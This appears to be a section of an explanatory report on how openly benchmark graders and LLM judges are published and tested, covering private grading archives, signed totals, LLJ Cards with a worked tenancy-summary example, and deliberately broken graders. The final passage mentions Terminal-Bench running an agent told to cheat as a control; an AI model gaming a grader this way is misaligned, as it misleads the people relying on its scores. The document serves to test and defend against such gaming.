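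Grading records can also stay private even when results are public. Hugging Face's *harbor-hf*, a tool for running benchmarks through Harbor, archives each run's sessions, logs and grader output in a private store before anyone can publish a result. The public website shows cleaned tables and information about the stored files. Hugging Face can trace a published number back to those records, but an outsider cannot regrade the outputs without access to the store.

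*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a study of a small model that improves by training on problems it sets itself, reveals even less about one of its exams. The researchers published only digitally signed totals and withheld the exam and the program that generates it. Readers can use the signature to confirm who issued the totals and that nobody has altered them since, but not to confirm that the questions were fair or the marking correct.

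#### Graders available only through their owner

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, relies mainly on experts who compare pieces of work without knowing who produced them. When OpenAI introduced the benchmark in 2025, it published 220 tasks and offered an automated grader as an online service. Outsiders could submit work and receive verdicts, so they could test the grader with control submissions, but they depended on OpenAI to keep the service running unchanged.

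MLCommons, an industry consortium, restricted access further for AILuminate, its test of how models respond to hazardous requests. For the first results, in December 2024, developers could not see the test prompts in advance and had no access to the model that graded the responses. This made it hard to tune a system to the test, but it also meant that developers who disagreed with a result could not run the grader to look for a mistake.

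### Documenting a judge with LLJ Cards

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard way to describe a judge model and how its builder tested it. ("LLJ" is short for "LLM as a judge".) Its 45 questions are divided into five cards, which cover the context, the evaluation criteria, prototyping, the final grading pipeline and the evaluation of the judge itself.

Imagine that a housing charity uses a chatbot to summarise tenancy agreements. A judge model passes a summary if it includes every clause that could cost the tenant money. Some of the charity's answers might be:

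| Card | Question, shortened | Charity's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context | What are the cases? | 200 summaries of English-language agreements |
| Evaluation criteria | What do the criteria miss? | Whether a tenant would understand the summary |
| Prototyping | Did you include hard cases? | Yes, 12 summaries that omit a costly clause |
| Pipeline | Is the judge proprietary, and is the code public? | The judge is open-weight and the code is public |
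| Pipeline | How is the final score computed? | Share of summaries passed, with unreadable replies counted as fails |
| Evaluation | Are you presenting non-aggregated results? | The judge passed 182 of 188 complete summaries and 4 of the 12 incomplete ones |
| Evaluation | What harm could incorrect results cause? | Tenants could miss a fee or a deadline |

The judge's verdict is correct for 190 of the 200 summaries, or 95%, but a grader that passed everything would have been right 94% of the time. The judge accepted a third of the 12 incomplete summaries. With so few examples, the 95% confidence interval for this false pass rate runs from about 10% to 65%. The charity should label more incomplete summaries before it relies on this judge.

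The cards also cover decisions that a code release can leave out. Chehbouni and colleagues ask which other models and prompts the builder tried, why the builder stopped adjusting the judge, whose values the criteria reflect, and whether the quality should be measured at all. An outsider could read all of the charity's code without learning that the charity had tried 30 prompts and kept the one that agreed best with its labels.

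None of the questions requires the builder to release the graded outputs, so a completed set of cards is not enough to regrade them. The answers are also self-reported. The researchers drew the questions from existing literature, mainly with text summarisation, safety training and data labelling in mind, and caution that the cards may not suit every other use. They did not test whether builders who complete the cards produce more accurate judges.

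### Open graders that give bad verdicts

The charity's judge is open-weight and its code is public, but it misses serious omissions. *Benchmark Factory* gives more extreme examples, because its researchers deliberately broke their grader to test their quality checks. One broken version read only the agent's description of its work, not the code. It still ranked the agents in the right order, but gave almost all of them scores between 0.90 and 1.00. Another lowered the pass mark to 10 out of 100, and between 98% and 100% of the code changes passed. Publishing either grader in full would make its scores easy to reproduce but no more accurate.

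A grader therefore has to be tested as well as published. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) recommends control submissions and a pilot comparison of the judge with people. Terminal-Bench checks new and changed tasks by running the reference solution, an agent that does nothing and an agent told to cheat. If the tests and environment are public, an outsider can repeat these runs and try ways of cheating that the builder overlooked.
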